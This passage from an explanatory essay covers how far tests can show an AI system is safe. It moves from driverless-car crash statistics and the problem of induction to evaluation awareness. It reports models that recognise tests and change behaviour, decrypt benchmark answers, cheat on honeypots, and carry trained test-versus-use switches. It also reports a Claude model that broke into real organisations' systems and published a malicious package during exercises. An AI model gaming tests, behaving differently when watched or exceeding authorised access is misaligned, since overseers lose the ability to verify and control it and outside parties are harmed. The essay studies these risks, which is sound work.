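Waymo's own researchers produced the comparison on its page, so a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, is a useful check. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is based on the crash reports that operators of driverless cars must send to the federal government. These include scrapes that no human driver would report, so the IIHS researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, counting doubtful cases as reportable. They found 64 reportable crashes of Waymo cars without a human driver, in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024.

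In the IIHS comparison, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same cities and years, with a plausible range of 60% to 75% after allowing for chance. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%. Waymo's own estimate of that reduction is almost the same, though its crash rates are higher. IIHS reports 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, while Waymo reports 0.67 and 3.77, partly because it adds an estimate of unreported human crashes. The agreement suggests that the result does not depend on one way of counting. Both comparisons rely on Waymo for the mileage, but the company would need to have overstated it more than fivefold to hide an injury rate as high as the human one.

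The IIHS study also shows that a short record without failures proves little. It found no fatal crashes of driverless Waymo cars in those 50 million miles. At the human rate in the same data, the expected number was about 1.1, so a fleet with that rate would have had none about a third of the time.

#### Objections to the comparison

Critics say Waymo's cars have had easier driving. Henry Liu, who directs a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that they had mostly kept to streets with limits of 35 miles an hour or less. Both comparisons leave out freeways for this reason, and Waymo also weights the human figures towards the districts where its cars drive most. The match is still imperfect, since nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human ones.

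Another objection is that many of the cars are empty, so fewer people can be injured in them. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 crashed Waymo cars had nobody inside. This must lower the number of injuries, but it cannot explain most of the difference, because airbags go off in empty cars too, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off.

The result also depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not by itself make a car "safe". A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans instead compared Waymo with New York's ride-hail drivers, and found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes overall but 1.5 times the rate of crashes with a death or serious injury. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, rejects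 that finding and points out that one of the three crashes behind it is the San Francisco crash, in which the Waymo was standing at a red light. Professional drivers are a reasonable standard for a taxi service, but three crashes are too few to show that Waymo falls below it.

The objection about software is harder to answer. Waymo's record combines many versions of its software, and Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. Waymo replies that it tests every release before using it, and that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for a reliable comparison. Both points can be true. If so, the record shows that Waymo's versions have been safe on average, but not whether the newest one is. The record also reflects the work of remote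 staff who can help the cars on request, so it may not apply to a service with fewer of them.

The claim that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than average human drivers, on the city streets where both drive, has therefore passed a serious test, but claims about deaths, or about driving on freeways or in snow, have not. No one can calculate a comparable crash rate for Waymo's competitors, because they have to report crashes but not the miles they drive.

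### Getting more from fewer failures

#### Counting milder events

When there are too few deaths to support a conclusion, one option is to count a more common outcome. The Argument calls this standard statistical practice for very rare outcomes, and infers from the large drop in serious injuries that deaths will probably be lower too. Waymo's figures give this inference some support, since they show a larger reduction in serious injuries than in injuries overall.

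The inference works only if mild and severe failures have similar causes. Among human drivers they often do, since speed and alcohol lead to both. But a machine can also fail in ways of its own. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a driverless Cruise car. The car then drove on for 20 feet with the pedestrian trapped beneath it, a mistake that a count of minor collisions would not have predicted. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bridge that carries a heavy load will carry a lighter one, but software has no such continuity and can fail on one particular combination of ordinary events. For the same reason, a low rate of small bookkeeping errors by the invoice agent would be little evidence of whether a skilled forger could get it to empty an account.

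#### Adding what engineers already know

The rule of three uses only the test results. Engineers usually also know something about a system's reliability from its design, simulations and earlier products. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Strigini and colleagues argue that such knowledge can reduce the number of test miles a driverless car needs, and propose a cautious way to include it.

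As a simplified example, suppose a car is either exactly as deadly as human drivers or ten times safer. If engineers are 90% sure before any driving that it is the safer kind, they can be 95% sure after about 76 million miles without a death. If they start at 50%, they need about 300 million miles without a death, slightly more than the rule of three requires.

So most of the assurance comes from the 90%, which needs justification. Littlewood and Strigini considered a developer whose method has produced n safe products out of n. For an observer who began with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next product is safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight safe products in a row, all similar to the new one. Those products must also have met the safety standard in question, which nobody could check for very rare failures. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining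 a good development record with a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but that the improvement is not dramatic.

#### Extrapolating from near misses

Unlike cars, language models let testers estimate the chance of a failure that did not occur in the test. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a request that got a safe answer may have had one chance in 100,000 of getting a harmful one. A test that records only "safe" misses that risk. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the chance of a harmful answer for each request in a sample. They then measure how the highest of these chances rises as the sample grows, and extend the trend to much larger numbers of requests. Their forecasts could predict harmful behaviour, including help with making dangerous chemicals, at up to a thousand times as many requests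 as they had tested.

A developer can use this method to predict a failure before any user has met it, which the rule of three doesn't allow. The method works only for kinds of harm the developer has thought to look for, and only if the sample resembles what users will send. If an attacker invents a type of request that the sample doesn't contain, the developer can't predict the resulting failures from the trend. Even a thousandfold extension would take a developer from 10,000 tests to ten million requests, which a service with a billion requests a day receives in about a quarter of an hour.

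## Why the same test results fit safe and unsafe systems

Passing more tests lowers the upper limit on an agent's failure rate only if the agent behaves in use as it did in the tests. Suppose the invoice agent refuses every forged bill below a million dollars and pays every one above it, and no test inbox contains a bill that large. Ten thousand clean tests can't distinguish this agent from one that never pays a forged bill, and neither could ten million more of the same kind. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the same evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses equally well.

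### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the colour word "grue" to illustrate the problem. A thing is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before a certain date, say 1 January 2036, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But "All emeralds are green" implies that an emerald first examined in 2036 will be green, while "All emeralds are grue" implies that it will be blue. It could be blue without any emerald changing colour, if the ones not examined before 2036 had been blue all along.

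Nobody believes that emeralds are grue, but it is hard to say why, because the same observations fit both hypotheses. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, lists the usual attempts to explain it, which are to object to the reference to time, restrict which words people may define, or call the property unnatural. The first attempt relies on the fact that "grue" mentions a date and "green" does not. Goodman replied that this depends on the words one starts with. If "bleen" is the reverse of "grue", someone who grew up with these two words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2036 and otherwise bleen", which mentions a date too. Goodman's own answer was that people have a long record of successful predictions using "green" and none using "grue".

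Whichever answer is right, it goes beyond the observations. The same is true of machine learning. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains that logic does not require any relationship between the data a program has seen and the data it hasn't, so every program that learns relies on assumptions about structure, known as its inductive bias.

Underdetermination also causes problems in practice, with hypotheses much more ordinary than Goodman's. A comment under Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) describes an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, so "collect the coin" and "go right" fitted the training equally well, and the program learned to go right. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training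 games fixed this. The fix was easy because the researchers knew which two hypotheses they had to separate.

Many safety tests of language models can give the same result for a model that would act well and a model that has merely learned which answers people approve of. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticises tests that describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. In one such test, the model plays a babysitter who can either keep a child safe or expose it to something potentially lethal, and both kinds of model give the right answer. In an invented example from the paper, a model is told in a questionnaire that its developer will retire it tomorrow and is asked whether it will secretly copy itself. An agent at work in the company would find the same news in an email, among chat messages about lunch and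 a fire safety policy, and nobody would ask it whether it planned to copy itself. According to the paper, it is still an open empirical question whether the questionnaire answer predicts what the agent would do.

### Arvan's argument

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, believes that no test can solve this problem. He set out a proof in the journal *AI & Society* and summarised it in January 2025 in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. It concerns alignment, the property of an AI system of pursuing what its developers or users intend, including when nobody checks. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

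1. Language models are so complex that researchers have to infer what a model has learned from observations of its outputs and its internal activity.
2. Any finite set of observations that fits an aligned function also fits unlimited misaligned ones. (A function here is a rule that assigns outputs to inputs.)
3. Therefore neither tests nor the study of a model's internals can show that the model is aligned.

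Arvan's example compares the function "tell humans the truth" with one that tells the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and lies from then on. All data from before that date fit both functions. The date has passed without any such event, but the argument still holds, because anyone can write the same function with a later date. However many of these hypotheses an observer refutes, there will always be others left to test.

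Arvan also concludes that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, however much evidence researchers collect. This stronger conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises alone.

### Can researchers only observe?

A tester can set a model's clock to 2036 today, but would have to wait until 2036 to see what an emerald looks like then. While its weights stay fixed, a model computes its outputs from its inputs, so it can respond to the date only if something in the input reveals it, and the tester can supply that input. The first premise leaves out this difference because it treats a model rather like a mine full of unseen emeralds. Testing how a model would behave with power over humanity is harder. Arvan points out that researchers can only simulate giving a model control of critical infrastructure. The model might recognise the simulation, and *Alignment Verifiability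 in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that finite tests may then fail to identify whether it is aligned.

Researchers can also look inside the model. If the invoice agent treats bills above a million dollars differently, something in its weights produces the difference. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) argues that techniques such as activation patching can reveal the causes of failures that behavioural tests miss. In activation patching, a researcher copies some of the internal numbers from one run of a model into another and checks whether the output changes. Arvan replies that what the parts of a network do is underdetermined too. A part that has tracked honesty in every run so far may do something else in an untried situation.

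He is largely right about today's methods. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that attempts to find beliefs or intentions inside a model are too fragile to succeed unless they are grounded in behaviour. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that a wrong or incomplete interpretation can create false confidence in a model's safety.

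But the premise has to hold for all future methods, and engineers have overcome similar limits before. In the forum thread *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, one reply gives the example of the circuit that divides numbers in a computer chip. Nobody lives long enough to test it on every pair of numbers, so the argument would imply that nobody can make sure it works. In 1994 Intel had to recall a chip that divided wrongly, at a cost of 475 million dollars. The company then began to verify its designs mathematically, which let its engineers reason from the design to every possible division at once. According to the reply, Intel avoided another major recall over a design error in the three decades that followed.

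A neural network has no comparable design, since nobody chose its weights. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) suggests building models with guarantees from the start, because no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. Until somebody builds a capable model this way, Arvan's first premise fairly describes what researchers can do, but he has not shown that it will always be true.

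### From many hypotheses to probable ones

The second premise is close enough to the truth for a tester's purposes. "Unlimited" is an exaggeration, because a network with a fixed number of weights, each stored to a fixed precision, can compute only finitely many functions. Belrose and Pope work out the figures for a small network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems. Once the network has learned 992 of them, the number of ways to answer all the others, rightly or wrongly, has about 430 million digits.

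But a large number of rival hypotheses can have a small total probability. Somebody might give a probability of 0.5% to the hypothesis that the invoice agent turns bad in its first year, 0.25% to the second year, 0.125% to the third, and so on forever. The probabilities of these infinitely many hypotheses add up to only 1%. Anyone who infers that misalignment is more probable because there are more misaligned functions has to assume that all the functions are about equally probable, which philosophers call the principle of indifference.

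The principle gives contradictory answers even in simple geometry. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, uses Bertrand's paradox as an example. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random straight line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the two ends of the line at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point on a radius and draws the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. The puzzle has no answer until somebody specifies how the line is chosen, and for an AI model the method of choosing is training.

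One reader objected that friendly goals take up a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any way of dividing them. The post's author replied that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce something cleverer than a mouse would produce legs. Clever animals have legs anyway, because evolution doesn't pick sequences evenly. The author still thinks that counting gives some evidence, but that this evidence weakens the less the counting resembles how training works.

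Training certainly does not make every function that fits the examples equally likely. If it did, the network trained on 992 addition problems would have failed on almost all new ones, but such networks do learn to add. Belrose and Pope also describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately produced networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on others. So such bad networks are possible, and their weights were often close to those of good networks. Ordinary training still produced a network that got 98.5% of new examples right.

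Belrose and Pope think training also favours aligned functions over those that switch to bad behaviour later. This is partly because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a model that switches to bad behaviour has to do so abruptly, in response to a subtle cue. But language models do sometimes change their behaviour abruptly, as they did when harmful requests were put into the past tense. And the program that ran past the coin shows that training may favour a different function from the one the developers wanted.

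### What a bridge has no reason to do

Arvan's argument seems to rule out far more than trust in AI. The thread on infinite alternatives applies it to gravity, which has worked every year so far but would also have done so if it were going to stop next year. Similarly, a bridge that has carried traffic for fifty years might collapse next year, and a friend who has always been faithful might not remain so.

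The argument would also rule out distrust. If a model has lied a thousand times, its record still fits the hypothesis that it will start telling the truth next week and never lie again. The argument would also count against Arvan's own remedy. In Scientific American he proposes controlling AI as societies control people, by rewarding good behaviour and deterring bad. But any evidence that deterrence works on a model is also finite, and fits the hypothesis that deterrence will stop working next year.

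Evidence of danger can be ambiguous. Arvan cites Microsoft's Sydney chatbot, which threatened to kill a philosophy professor. The threat refutes the claim that Sydney never threatens anybody, but it doesn't show why Sydney made it. *Position* (2026), a paper on research into misaligned models, asks researchers who report such behaviour to write down two to five other explanations, such as role-play, confusion or obedience to instructions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, explains in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the opacity of models makes it hard both to rule out bad behaviour and to find firm evidence of the risk.

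The best reply to the comparison with bridges is that a capable AI system, unlike a bridge, might have a reason to behave well only until people trust it. Suppose a model has a goal that its developers would remove if they knew about it. It then has a reason to behave well while they can still retrain it, and to behave differently once they can't stop it. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls such systems schemers. If a wide variety of goals would lead a capable model to scheme, and schemers perform well in training, he asks why anyone should assume that training has produced something else.

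This also weakens the comparison with the addition network. A network that has memorised 992 answers and learned nothing else will get the next problem wrong, so an ordinary test exposes it. A schemer would get the next problem right on purpose. Networks' usual success on new test questions is therefore good evidence against memorising but very little evidence against scheming.

The reply applies only to systems that have lasting goals and understand their own situation well enough to plan around it. It gives no reason to suspect that a program that reads X-rays behaves safely only during tests. For more capable systems, researchers disagree about whether training will produce such goals. Belrose and Pope regard a model's "goals" as a description people apply to a collection of learned habits, and put the chance that scheming will emerge on its own at perhaps 0.1% or less. Cappelen, Goldstein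 and Hawthorne, philosophers who question whether alignment is viable, defend the claim that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones. Because this dispute is about how training works, researchers can make progress on it by studying training, which they couldn't do if it depended on the number of conceivable functions.

People are an intermediate case. A treasurer may behave honestly for twenty years to gain sole control of the accounts and then steal. Organisations hire treasurers anyway, because they know a good deal about what people want and how often treasurers steal, and because auditors and courts can detect and punish theft. For a new kind of AI system, much of this knowledge is missing.

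### What a thousand clean tests change

Bayes' rule shows how much a buyer should learn from tests. The buyer multiplies the probability of each hypothesis before the test by the probability of the result if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the products so that they add to 100%.

Suppose the buyer considers three hypotheses about the invoice agent. At the start, the buyer is 90% sure that it is safe and never fails. There is a 9% chance that it is ordinarily flawed and fails 1% of tests, and a 1% chance that it behaves well only under test. An ordinarily flawed agent passes 1,000 independent tests in a row with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The other two kinds of agent are certain to pass. After 1,000 clean tests, the probability that the agent behaves well only under test is therefore

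0.01 / (0.90 + 0.09 × 0.00004 + 0.01) ≈ 0.011.

| Clean tests | Safe | Ordinarily flawed | Well behaved only under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 95.4% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 98.9% | 0.0004% | 1.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 98.9% | practically 0 | 1.1% |

The tests were worth running because they cut the chance that something is wrong with the agent from 10% to 1.1%, by nearly ruling out an ordinary flaw. But the odds that the agent is safe, rather than behaving well only under test, stayed at 90 to 1 because both hypotheses predicted the same results. The probability that it behaves well only under test rose slightly, from 1.0% to 1.1%, because the probability of an ordinary flaw fell and the difference was split between the other two hypotheses.

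The starting figures are assumptions, and the tests barely change the third one. A buyer who agrees with Belrose and Pope and starts at 0.1% ends at about 0.11%. A buyer who starts by thinking the third hypothesis is as likely as safety ends at about 50% for each. A million more tests of the same kind would not bring these two buyers closer to agreement.

A clean record in real use can refute a version of the third hypothesis in which the agent behaves badly by a certain date, but not one in which it is waiting for an opportunity that hasn't come yet.

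The buyer needs a check on which the two kinds of agent would tend to give different results. Suppose a method for examining a model's internals raises an alarm for half of the agents that behave well only under test, and for 5% of safe ones. If the buyer applies it after the 1,000 tests and it raises no alarm, the probability that the agent is unsafe falls from 1.1% to about 0.6%. If it raises an alarm, the probability rises to 10%, so the agent is still far more likely to be safe than not. To measure the two alarm rates, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know, such as models they trained to misbehave on a cue. They then have to assume that a model that developed such behaviour by itself would look similar inside.

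## Systems that can tell when they are being tested

An agent can behave well in tests but not in real work if its inputs differ between the two. The difference may be trivial. For example, every supplier in the invoice agent's test inboxes might have an invented name, or the inboxes might contain no junk mail. Training could unintentionally make the agent's caution depend on such a detail.

In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software designed to recognise an official emissions test and clean up the exhaust while the test lasted. On the road the cars emitted far more than the law allowed. The test instruments were accurate, but they measured emissions only during the test.

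Measurement usually assumes that measuring a thing doesn't change it. This holds for a sack of flour, but people often behave differently when they know someone is studying them, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. AI models can have a similar problem because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to identify a situation as a test, rightly or wrongly. This matters because, as Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains, when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

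### Noticing, saying and acting

A model may notice a test without mentioning it, and may also mention a test without changing its behaviour. In a forum post, Ivanov quotes testers who planted false labels in tasks for OpenAI's GPT-5. The model refused more often when a label suggested that the task was part of a test of dangerous hacking skills, or that the testers wanted a refusal. It rarely mentioned this influence in its final answer, but its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before answering) did seem to show that it knew about the test.

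Counting such remarks can also exaggerate a change in awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more comments about being tested than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed this mainly to the newer model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently. Anthropic therefore also tried to measure awareness that the model did not put into words, as part of the system card for Mythos Preview.

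Models' awareness of being tested has grown quickly, however researchers measure it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) puts the rate at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models that developers had trained further by rewarding successful attempts. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

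Sometimes a model's awareness that it is being tested has an obvious effect on its score. BrowseComp measures how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers, so its success in those cases was no evidence that it could search. The effect on safety tests is harder to spot, because a model that behaves well because it thinks it is being tested produces the result the tester hoped for. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests of alignment.

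### A theorem about recognisable tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, worked out formally what a test can establish if the model may respond to signs of it. The theorem uses these definitions:

- The test regime E is a fixed test procedure. It allows only a finite set H_E of exchanges between tester and model, and the tester observes nothing else.
- The signal Z(E) is anything the model can observe that is correlated with the regime. For the invoice agent, it could be the absence of junk mail.
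- A hypothesis θ specifies how the model behaves in every possible exchange, given whatever signal it observes.
- The indistinguishability set of θ contains every hypothesis that gives each possible test record the same probability as θ does.

Santos-Grueiro calls a model evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on such a signal. This definition covers more than recognising a test, since a model's behaviour could depend on the absence of junk mail without the model representing anything about tests.

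The theorem assumes that the tester observes behaviour only within H_E, that behaviour depends on the signal in some of the hypotheses under consideration, and that two of the hypotheses, θ and θ′, agree throughout H_E but disagree somewhere outside it. Under these conditions, no behavioural test with regime E can distinguish θ from θ′.

To prove this, Santos-Grueiro writes the probability of a test record as a product of the probabilities of the tester's inputs and the model's responses, averaged over the values of the signal. The tester chooses inputs by the same procedure under both hypotheses, and the model's responses have the same probabilities because the hypotheses agree throughout H_E. Each possible record therefore has the same probability under θ as under θ′, so collecting more records of the same kind cannot distinguish the two.

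The proof is short because the third condition already contains most of the conclusion. If two hypotheses predict the same thing for everything the tester can see, the tester cannot tell them apart, whether or not the model responds to a signal. This is the underdetermination that Arvan relies on, restricted to one test procedure. The signal adds an ordinary mechanism by which a model could behave differently on work that looks much the same to the tester.

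Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to reach a goal on a grid with deadly lava tiles. In the test layouts, blue guardrails always surround the safe bridge. One version of the agent avoids lava everywhere. Another also tries to save steps, and takes a risky shortcut wherever there are few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first version failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%.

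Santos-Grueiro says explicitly that the theorem doesn't show that tests are useless or that a model which passes them is deceiving anyone. The theorem also applies to only one regime at a time. Anyone who tests the agents without guardrails is using a different regime and will see the difference almost at once, but they first have to know that the guardrails are what to remove.

#### How much a test gives away

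Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit that is more useful to someone designing a test. Let R be the setting, which is either a test or real use, with equal probability. Let I(Z; R) be the mutual information between the signal and the setting, a measure of how much the signal reveals about which of the two it is. If V is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any behaviour, then

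V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R)).

Suppose the invoice agent could use its inputs to guess whether it is being tested, and would be right at best 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The mutual information is then about 0.005, measured with natural logarithms, so V is at most 0.10. This means no behaviour can be more than 10 percentage points more common in real use than in the test. If the agent could guess correctly 90% of the time, the limit would rise to 86 points, which rules out very little.

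So making a test harder to recognise limits how misleading it can be, even if it never becomes perfectly realistic. But 10 points is still far too much to support a claim that the agent pays a forged bill in fewer than one in a million inboxes. Z covers everything the agent can observe, including which tasks it receives, so a test suite with many more forgeries than real inboxes contain is much easier to recognise as a test.

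#### A model with a switch

To show that a real language model can satisfy the conditions, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to output a label meaning "refuse" when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated, and a label meaning "comply" when told it was in ordinary use. On new prompts it chose the right label 100% of the time in both cases, so a tester who always announced the evaluation in those words would have seen only refusals.

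Santos-Grueiro then reworded the announcements without changing their meaning. Over 2,880 trials, split evenly between the two kinds of announcement, the model gave the right label only 15.9% of the time. Santos-Grueiro calls the shortfall from 100%, about 0.84, the policy risk gap.

That number does not measure the chance that a model that passed the test would misbehave elsewhere. In two thirds of the trials the model gave no valid label, and in the other 960 it answered "refuse" 959 times, whatever the announcement meant. So the rewording mostly broke the switch rather than revealing a model that complied whenever the announcement of a test was missing.

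The experiment shows that training can easily install a switch of this kind. Santos-Grueiro takes this as evidence against the view that training naturally favours simpler models without one. But the training examples required a switch, so the experiment can't show how often a model would acquire one when its training doesn't require it.

### What the laboratories report

For models in actual use, Anthropic has published an estimate of how often awareness changes what a model does. It comes from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made.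 These are the shares of transcripts that scored 6 or more:

| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Mythos 5.2 may have recognised more than 43% of the audits as tests, because awareness that did not affect its choices gets a lower score. The figure also depends on whether the investigator's tools read the model correctly.

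Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic says little or nothing about the size or direction of the effect. A model that takes a situation for a test might add a warning, refuse outright, or take more risks because nothing real seems to be at stake. Any of these could count towards the 43% of transcripts affected. Suppose an audit finds misconduct in 2% of transcripts. The rate without awareness would still be 2% if awareness only made the model more polite, but it could be as high as 45% if awareness prevented misconduct in all of the 43%. Readers need to know which is closer to the truth, and they can't work that out from the share of affected transcripts.

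OpenAI has found the same trend. Its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. In early December 2026 the company said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Besides running fixed tests, OpenAI monitors models during training and while its own staff use them, and runs auditing agents that search for misbehaviour.

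#### Which way the effect goes

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, although awareness of being tested might be expected to make models look safer than they are. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was about.

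Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the agents were told. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the test's objective shifted the success rate substantially, in one direction when the named objective was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. The invoice agent, for example, might try to get into a locked folder if it thought the test was about persistence, but stop and ask if it thought the test was about respecting limits. A tester who recorded only that the agent had recognised a test would not be able to predict which it would do.

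*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment in which a model cheated much less when told it was being tested, which is the effect most people worry about. The experiment used a honeypot, a test that tempts a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, which shares a system card with Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the older Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%.

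This work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result for Fable 5.1 is also ambiguous, because the model may cheat whether or not it recognises a test, or it may have already recognised the honeypot, so that the extra line gave it no new information. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated on most of the honeypots but then cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so its honeypot results were a poor guide to its honesty elsewhere.

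Hsu and Arnesen found that announcing a test made no significant difference, while peralice found that it sharply reduced one model's cheating. Nobody can therefore correct a published score by subtracting a standard allowance for awareness. But a developer can make a refutable claim about a model's evaluation invariance, Cheema's term for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being evaluated. For example, a developer could claim that announcing a test changes the model's cheating rate by less than five percentage points, and peralice's result would refute that claim for Fable 5.2 in that environment.

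### When a model takes real systems for a test

A model can also mistake real use for a test. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

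In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes that they all belonged to security firms that scan new packages. The model used login details leaked by one of these firms to get into that firm's live database. Throughout, it wrote that it was in a simulation, and it treated the scanners that installed the package as a scripted part of the exercise.

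Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It said then that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they mistook those targets for part of the simulation. By September, the company had decided that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

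#### What Mythos 5 made of the evidence

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that it was acting on a real system by showing separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence that way for only about 1% of its actions. For 72% it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and for the rest it did not address whether the system was real.

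Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. When it added stronger signs that the target was real, just before the model committed to publishing the package, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. The model still went beyond the exercise in about 45% of replays, about the same share as without those signs. An unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

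Weakening the model's apparent belief that it was in a simulation mostly didn't change what it did, which suggests that a sincere belief wasn't driving its behaviour. Anthropic describes the behaviour as a mixture of biased reasoning and recklessness, and found no evidence that the model was aware of being misleading. METR, an outside evaluator, is investigating the incidents independently.

Recognising that a target is real isn't enough to prevent harm either. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the company it was attacking as real, but treated it as part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online during a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

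#### What this means for tests

These incidents suggest that a model that suspects it is being tested can behave worse than it otherwise would, as well as better. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. A model that has completed many simulated tasks may treat real ones as if they had no consequences either.

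Anthropic had seen no sign of misconduct this severe in its tests before release. It had never tried an exercise that combined signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty the incidents had created.

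The attempt to reproduce the main incident shows how hard such tests are to interpret, whether or not the model causes harm. In a simulated copy, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted this way only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might therefore attack a real company, or they might attack only targets they have correctly identified as simulated. The result cannot verify that they are dangerous, and a test without harmful actions could not have verified that they were safe.

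Short tests can also mislead if they end soon after stating a rule, because a model may follow the rule less often later. Anthropic interrupted replays of the incident with a reminder to leave alone any system the task did not name. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three more steps had passed.

### Making tests from real use

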